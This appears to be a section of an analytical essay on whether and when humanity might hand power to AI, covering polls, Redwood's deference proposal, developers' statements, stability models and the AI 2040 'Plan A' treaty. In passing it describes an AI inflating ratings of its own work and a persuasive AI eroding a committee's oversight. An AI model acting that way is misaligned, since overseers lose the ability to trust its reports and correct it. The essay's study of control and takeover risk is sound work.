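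A handover might be permanent, which is also a reason to delay it, and this reason does not depend on democracy. Suppose that a good AI ruler would be worth 100 to humanity, a bad one −1,000, and keeping control 0. If people are 90% sure that the AI is good, handing over now is worth −10 on average. If they first spend ten years on tests that expose 80% of bad AIs and never reject a good one, and the delay loses a tenth of a good AI's benefit, the average is 61. Waiting is better unless people are already more than about 98.8% sure. These numbers are invented, and the case for haste is stronger if many people would die because of the delay, but people need more confidence to justify a handover if they cannot undo it.

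Some people would also miss what they used to do for themselves. Teslo complains that the optimists have no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to optimise a computer-controlled speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run. After a couple of days of prompts, the friend had a new world record but none of the skill. For a person who cares only about results, this is a gain with no loss. The same is true for a country that cares only about good government and gets it from AI.

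### What the public thinks

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI developers describe. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that Americans did not see these utopian visions as positive. Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, cites a recent poll in which a large majority rejected living carefree, like well-cared-for pets, while AI did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions.

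Few people would choose to call themselves pets, so a poll question that uses the word probably overstates the opposition. A question about an AI that runs hospitals well and answers to parliament would probably get a different answer. The polls are better evidence against Alexander's fifth form than against the milder ones.

The people building AI seem to have different opinions. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside the AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay, so her estimate is more an informed impression than a measurement. If she is roughly right, the people with the most influence over whether a handover happens are also the most willing to accept one. Teslo quotes a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team who told an interviewer that people should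 be angry at him and everyone else developing AI, but that he would not meet those people because "we live in a bubble".

Polls also measure what people say about a complete handover, but people may never vote on one. People often tell pollsters they value their privacy, then give it away one app at a time. They could give up their share of power the same way, through a series of choices that each seem minor.

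### When refusing costs too much

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny write that as AI grows more capable, avoiding deference on more and more decisions becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible", which puts pressure even on people who oppose handover. By deference they mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. An AI about as clever as a top human expert might run more than thirty times faster than a person, so a developer that waited for human judgement would fall behind competitors that didn't.

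People can give up control that they would all rather keep. Suppose that 100 firms each gain 3 by letting AI make their main decisions. Each firm that does so also weakens society's ability to steer itself, which causes a loss of 5 spread equally over all 100 firms. A firm that delegates gains 3 and loses only 0.05 from its own decision, so it delegates whatever the others do. If all 100 delegate, each gains 3 and loses 5. Each firm would therefore vote for a rule that stopped all of them from delegating, even though it would not refuse to delegate on its own.

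Some developers say they feel this pressure. Teslo told the *New York Times*, in remarks Mowshowitz reproduces, that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they cannot stop on their own. Amodei gave a military example in February 2026, saying that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. Someone who opposes rule by AI could accept each such step as a response to the other side's last one.

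Greenblatt and Stastny want people to hand over only some of their power. They treat deference as a matter of degree, both in how much people trust AIs and in which decisions they hand over, so a developer might let AIs handle one task entirely while closely checking their work on others. The aim is for AIs to get the world through a dangerous period while continuing to let some group of humans, or an institution that humans ultimately run, correct them. People would still decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth.

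The plan depends on what Greenblatt and Stastny call a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first AIs that people rely on are good enough, they will work on making their successors more aligned and wiser, so small faults shrink from one generation to the next. The AIs' trustworthiness would then be in a stable equilibrium. Greenblatt and Stastny feel fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but say it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach.

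Staying in the basin takes effort that could have gone into more capable AI. If a careful developer has to spend half as much effort on trustworthiness as on capability, progress that takes a careless rival six months takes the careful developer nine. The careful developer then needs a three-month lead to finish at the same time. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, after a good start, AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, partly because the AIs could gain more time themselves. They also say that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that they would much prefer to have longer to prepare.

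Their plan makes it more likely that people who hand over decisions will survive doing so, but it does less to preserve the human share afterwards. Greenblatt and Stastny expect human thinking to become very uncompetitive once the AIs are working well, which would give firms and governments a continuing reason not to take decisions back. People would keep control of the long-run questions only if the AIs, or some binding agreement, protected them from the same competition.

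### Approving what an abler adviser proposes

People could give up their share of power even without competition if those in charge come to agree with their AI. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee no longer objects to what its superintelligence proposes. Approving everything may be its best policy, so the committee need not be lazy or corrupt.

Suppose a committee judges proposals correctly 70% of the time and blocks the ones it thinks are bad. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals from advisers of different quality.

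| Proposals that are good | Good proposals blocked | Bad proposals blocked | How many times worse a bad proposal must be for blocking to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 70 | 4 |
| 99% | 297 | 7 | 42 |
| 99.9% | 300 | 0.7 | 428 |

The committee is equally competent in every row. As the adviser improves, nearly all the committee's objections become mistakes, and a committee that learns from experience will stop objecting. Its approval then gives the public no information about whether a proposal is good.

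The last column suggests which objections are worth keeping. A bad road scheme would not do 428 times as much harm as a good one would do good, but a bad proposal to give up the power to dismiss the AI might. Overseers could therefore let the AI have its way on most matters and refuse by default anything that would be hard to reverse. They would have to list the hard-to-reverse decisions in advance and without the AI's help, because asking it what belonged on the list would mean relying on the judgement they were trying to check.

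The calculation also assumes that the committee knows how good its adviser is. It learns this mostly from results, which the AI itself may report. If the AI is persuasive enough to reduce the committee's accuracy to 50%, the committee's decisions to block proposals are no better than chance, though its members may still feel they understood and agreed with every decision.

### What the developers say

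Executives at the leading companies now publicly reject handing society over to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept such a handover. But according to Mills, Elon Musk repeated his view that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", though he has also backed technology that connects brains to computers to help people keep up.

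Much of this criticism is aimed at Anthropic. On 25 November 2026, Mills reported, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also described an old company slide, made public through litigation, that envisioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

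Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes giving AI the job of governing, but thinks letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases. He also said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

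The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit the distinction. When he said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, he could have been talking about tasks such as driving. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to fit. It suggests a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources, which is a large part of governing, according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps following values derived from people.

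Observers disagree about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz checked the denial against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent. The closest he found to a contrary statement was the slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts the company fully approved. Williams finds it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and thinks other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) argues that, whatever Amodei believes or says about governance, building machines that replace people is undemocratic because nobody voted for them.

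Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the acceptance of handover the "silent consensus" of AI safety circles. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has denied and disavowed it, according to Mowshowitz. Ball works for a direct competitor of Anthropic, and the companies have reasons to say popular things. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public a week before Amodei's reply, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions will feed a backlash. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

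Many of the denials are probably sincere, and they make it less likely that a company will hand over power on principle. But they are weak evidence of what the same executives would do if a rival pulled ahead by deferring more to its AI.

### Delegated work and delegated power

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does:

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
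| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude led, under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude wrote | Over 90% in September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes that still needed a human to steer or contribute | About 88% in October 2026 |

The results measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. AI can write nearly every line of a program while a person decides what it should do, so the figures of over 90% of the code and 88% of the changes could both be true of one company. Leading a piece of research is closer to making decisions than writing code is, which makes the rise to 26% the most striking result in the table. But Anthropic got that figure by having its own models rate the work. A model may rate its own part too generously, and the company would need human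 raters to find out.

None of these figures measures power. A newspaper editor who writes no articles can still decide what the paper prints and fire a reporter who writes half of it. Anthropic's managers could in principle let Claude lead all of their research and still choose the research goals, stop any project and replace the model. They would keep most of their power as long as they understood enough to use it.

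The figures could also understate the loss. Google DeepMind's 88% may include someone who added a comment to a change that AI planned, wrote and tested, as well as someone who redesigned it. The remaining 12% might be trivial corrections or might include changes to the software that monitors the AIs. A research director who picks one of three projects on a list has made a decision, but if Claude wrote the list, it has much of the power.

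Delegating work affects power indirectly. Staff who no longer lead research gradually lose the ability to judge it, and a company that has reorganised itself around AI would find it expensive to go back. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months leaves little time to maintain those skills.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would show how quickly the pressure to defer to AIs was growing. To learn who was in charge, an inspector would also need to know who can change the AIs' instructions and when someone last stopped a project that the AIs wanted to continue.

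## How long an unstable arrangement could last

People who gradually approve more delegation to AI keep some power until the process ends, which could take months or centuries. How long an unstable arrangement lasts depends on how quickly small imbalances grow, how large a shock it takes to upset the arrangement, and how soon people can correct problems.

### Falling off a knife-edge

Near a knife-edge, an imbalance grows in proportion to its own size. If it starts at d₀ and grows at a rate g, it reaches a size D after a time of

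T = (1/g) · ln(D/d₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the tipping version of the one-variable model, with k at 1 per year and the balance at one half, g is 0.25 per year. The table shows how long the human share takes to move 0.1 away from the balance, at that rate and at one 48 times as fast. At the faster rate, an imbalance grows about 2.7-fold every month.

| Initial imbalance | Time if g = 0.25 per year | Time if g = 12 per year |
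|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 years | 10 weeks |
| 0.001 | 18 years | 20 weeks |
| 0.000001 | 46 years | 50 weeks |

At the slower rate, each tenfold increase in how precisely power is divided makes the arrangement last only nine years longer. A constitution that balanced power to within one part in a million would still fail within a lifetime at the slower rate and within a year at the faster one.

Nobody could keep the balance that precise, because elections, inventions and accidents keep disturbing it. If these disturbances move the human share by about 0.005 in a typical year, even an arrangement that starts in perfect balance lasts only about 13 years on average at the slower rate.

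### Waiting for a rare push

A metastable arrangement can last much longer. It recovers from ordinary disturbances and ends only when a rare, large one pushes it past the point from which it can recover. Diamond is an example. At ordinary pressure graphite is the more stable form of carbon, but the atoms in diamond need so much energy to rearrange that diamonds last indefinitely for practical purposes.

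The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out in 1940 how long such a state lasts on average. Roughly,

T = t₀ · e^R

Here t₀ is about the time the system needs to recover from a small push, and R is the height of the barrier around the state divided by the strength of the random shocks. If t₀ is one year, raising R from 5 to 10 lengthens the time from about 150 years to about 22,000.

Larger shocks shorten the expected life just as sharply. The strength of the shocks in this formula depends on the square of their size, so doubling the typical shock cuts an R of 10 to 2.5 and the expected life from 22,000 years to about 12. A long record of peace is also only weak evidence of a high barrier. An arrangement that lasts 100 years on average has a 45% chance of surviving its first 80, so the eight decades without a nuclear war since 1945 can't show whether deterrence would last a century or many millennia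 on average.

Kramers' law assumes many small, independent shocks. If an invention that let one AI defeat all the others came once every 50 years on average, the arrangement would last about 50 years, however well it coped with everything else.

Mutual dependence, trade or rivalry among AIs might each create a barrier that protects shared power. Most of these barriers would fall as AI came to need people less, so an arrangement that began with an R of 10 would not stay at 10.

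### Correcting in time

People can also hold a system on a knife-edge by correcting it continually. Most people can balance a broom upright on one palm, but not a pencil, because the pencil falls before the hand can respond. The simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = g · x(t) − c · x(t − τ)

where x is the imbalance, c is the strength of the correction and τ is the delay before it takes effect. The correction responds to the imbalance as it was a time τ ago. Some value of c will hold the system only if g times τ is below 1. When g is 0.25 per year, the delay must be under four years, and when g is 12 it must be under one month.

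A short enough delay is necessary, but the correction must also have the right strength. If it is too weak the imbalance keeps growing, and if it is too strong the system swings from side to side, further each time. These are the strengths that work when g is 0.25:

| Delay | Weakest correction that works | Strongest correction that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.63 |
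| 3 years | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 years | None | None |

The later a government learns of a problem, the more exactly it must judge its response. Good forecasts can allow a longer delay, because people can respond to the imbalance they expect by the time they act. Forecasts don't help with surprises, which grow by a factor of e^(gτ) before any response arrives, where g is the imbalance's growth rate per year and τ is the delay in years. If g is 12 and the delay is three months, a surprise grows about 20-fold.

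### When AI sets the pace

American voters choose a president every four years, which is already at the limit when g is 0.25. If AI raised g to 12, the limit would fall to one month, and a legislature that needed a year to pass a law would be twelve times too slow.

More frequent shocks can also shorten the life of a metastable arrangement. If AI made shocks ten times as frequent while courts, markets and governments recovered at their old pace, an R of 10 would fall to 1. The expected life would drop from 22,000 years to about three, though the formula is only rough at such a low ratio.

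AI might also speed up correction. If it sped up everything equally, g times τ would stay the same and people could correct errors as well as before. But if everything ran 48 times as fast, an arrangement that would have lasted 200 years at the old pace would last about four years.

Equal speeds are unlikely, because correction involves several steps and some of them need people. Suppose a government takes 18 months to notice and analyse a problem and another six to deliberate. If AI made the first stage a hundred times faster, the total would fall from 24 months to just over six. The government could then cope with a g of about 1.9 instead of 0.5, still far below 12.

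To respond faster than that, people must decide in advance how to respond or let AI decide. American stock exchanges, for example, have a rule that normally halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The rule works because everyone can see the index and agrees on what it measures. Where nobody can specify the trigger in advance, AI would have to judge when to act, and people would keep the arrangement by giving up some of the power it was meant to preserve.

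### A plan to hold the middle until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes, year by year, how governments might keep people in charge for another decade. The scenario is what the group recommends, not what it expects. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The authors think the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies still train new models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it, at about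 the level of the best human experts. They then use vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside sealed data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone lives partly on a dividend from AI's output. By then people have lost most of the influence they had because their work was needed, and their power depends on their governments' control of the chips.

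Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. One is that arms treaties lapse. The START agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. By one estimate, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous models may eventually need so little equipment that anyone could hide it.

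If such a deal lasted 30 years on average, with the same risk of collapse every year, it would have a 72% chance of surviving ten years and a 19% chance of surviving fifty. The authors also think that even a well-run complete halt, which they call Plan S, would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026). They would prefer a halt if they thought the deal was stable and that more capable AIs would do little for safety.

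The pause described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, has a flexible end date and can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do.

### If the deal breaks down

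Under Plan A, research on better algorithms slows sharply, but the world keeps building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson compares them to flammable structures built inside a city that is trying to keep out a fire. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so it would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040.

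The delay rule shows what this would require of the other side. Suppose an explosion would take a year without the extra computing power, and a cheat's lead would then grow at a rate of 12 per year.

| When the deal breaks down | Length of the explosion | Longest delay that correction can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the build-up | 1 year | 1 month |
| 2033 | 2 weeks | 29 hours |
| 2040 | 15 hours | 73 minutes |

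The plan deals with this by making the build-up reversible. America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other to keep running. This is a clever way to shorten the delay, since either country could stop the other's chips by withholding the messages. But Davidson points out that a country that cheats might secretly disable the mechanism first, or copy its best model elsewhere before losing its data centres.

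He worries most about the choice to retaliate. If America cheated, China could retaliate only by accepting the loss of its own data centres, and eventually of its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of its physical economy. It would also still be behind. A president who took a few days to decide might lose the chance to respond.

The evidence might be unclear too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) contrasts the plan with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a launch. The sign of an intelligence explosion would be more like a judgment from experts who often disagree. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning after release, and the two presidents bargain and shout until they agree to ban it. An author replied that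 even this is better than no deal, and invited better proposals.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AIs could destroy the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That could cut the delay to minutes, but a false alarm would then wreck most of the world's industry. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of this happening within a decade would be nearly 10%. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. An automatic response would have left him no time to make that judgment.

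AI might instead make cheating harder. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a broadly favourable review, expects enforcement to be weak when the deal starts and to improve as AI does. The scenario has reliable lie detectors for both people and AIs by 2037, after which anyone who refuses a test looks guilty. The review is about 70% confident that lie detection will become reliable in time. It also doubts that speed is the main danger, because an explosion in 2040 would begin with much better knowledge of alignment than one in 2030. Breaking the deal would thus become harder for one reason and easier for another, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

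Other proposals would reduce g instead of the delay. Davidson leans toward banning new data centres and chip factories and letting algorithms improve slowly, so that less computing power would be available if the arrangement broke down. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader went further and proposed dismantling the machines that make advanced chips. If the deal then failed, rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, long enough for ordinary diplomacy to restore the deal. An author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but noted that a hidden project would be more dangerous if nobody else had much computing power.

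### What happens in 2040

Once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. This includes final say over nuclear weapons, so the AIs would refuse a leader who ordered an unprovoked launch. Humans keep the "policy layer" and make everyday political decisions. The result of this trust handoff resembles rule under a watchman. Shared power continues after 2040, but it then depends on the AIs' restraint instead of on inspectors and the threat of retaliation. The AIs need not build superintelligence at once, and Alexander would let them take until 2100 if they asked.

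Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who consulted on the project, thinks this handover comes far too quickly. He also finds it hard to tell which parts of the scenario its authors want and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) points out that the authors would prefer a slower handover too. Ngo worries that presenting a fast one as the best achievable outcome may make slower ones look politically impossible.

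In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and the handover follows two years later. Ngo argues that most people could not understand and consent to the change in that time, and that international regulators would be making a choice that belongs to each country's citizens. The United States would hold no presidential election between 2036 and November 2040.

Ngo also questions how urgent the deal is. He expects domestic political conflict to make both governments cautious about AI, and thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of national laws. He argues that AI's effects on the world have lagged well behind its test scores, which suggests a lower g than the authors assume and more time to correct mistakes. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that AI's use in AI research is itself a major effect on the world.

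The reasons for a handover in 2040 are weaker if Ngo is right about the pace of AI progress. They are also weaker if the lie detectors work, because a deal that nobody can secretly break doesn't need a new guardian two or three years later. The case for a quick handover is strongest if AI progress is fast and the deal is becoming more fragile.

### How long is long enough

Someone who values shared power for its own sake gains something from every year it lasts. But Plan A is mainly meant to provide time to prepare. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that a delay would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings. For that purpose, the arrangement needs to last long enough to make the next step safe, and it may collapse first.

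A simple model can compare the two. Suppose that handing over now has a 50% chance of ending badly, and that work done under the deal halves this risk every five years. The deal has a constant risk of collapse, and a collapse starts a race. In one version the race also has a 50% chance of ending badly, and in the other it has a 70% chance because computing power has built up. The table gives the best time to hand over and the chance that things end well.

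| Average life of the deal | Race ends badly 50% of the time | Race ends badly 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | After 2 years: 54% | At once: 50% |
| 30 years | After 12 years: 77% | After 9 years: 71% |
| 100 years | After 19 years: 88% | After 17 years: 85% |

Even a short-lived deal is worth having if its collapse leaves the world no worse off than before. But if the collapse makes the race more dangerous, a deal that lasts less than about three years on average does more harm than good. The numbers are invented, so the fact that some of these dates are close to Plan A's ten years is not evidence for 2040.

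AI could shorten the time needed to prepare. In the interview, Kokotajlo says a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and that humans working alone might fail even in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years. If they halved the risk every year, and the deal had an average life of 30 years, the best time to hand over would come after only about four years, even with the more dangerous race.

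Winning public consent would not speed up nearly as much. Kokotajlo expects AI assistants to speed up social change, but not to the pace the AIs themselves could reach. If the safety work took four years but most citizens needed ten to understand the choice and vote on it, the arrangement would have to last ten years.
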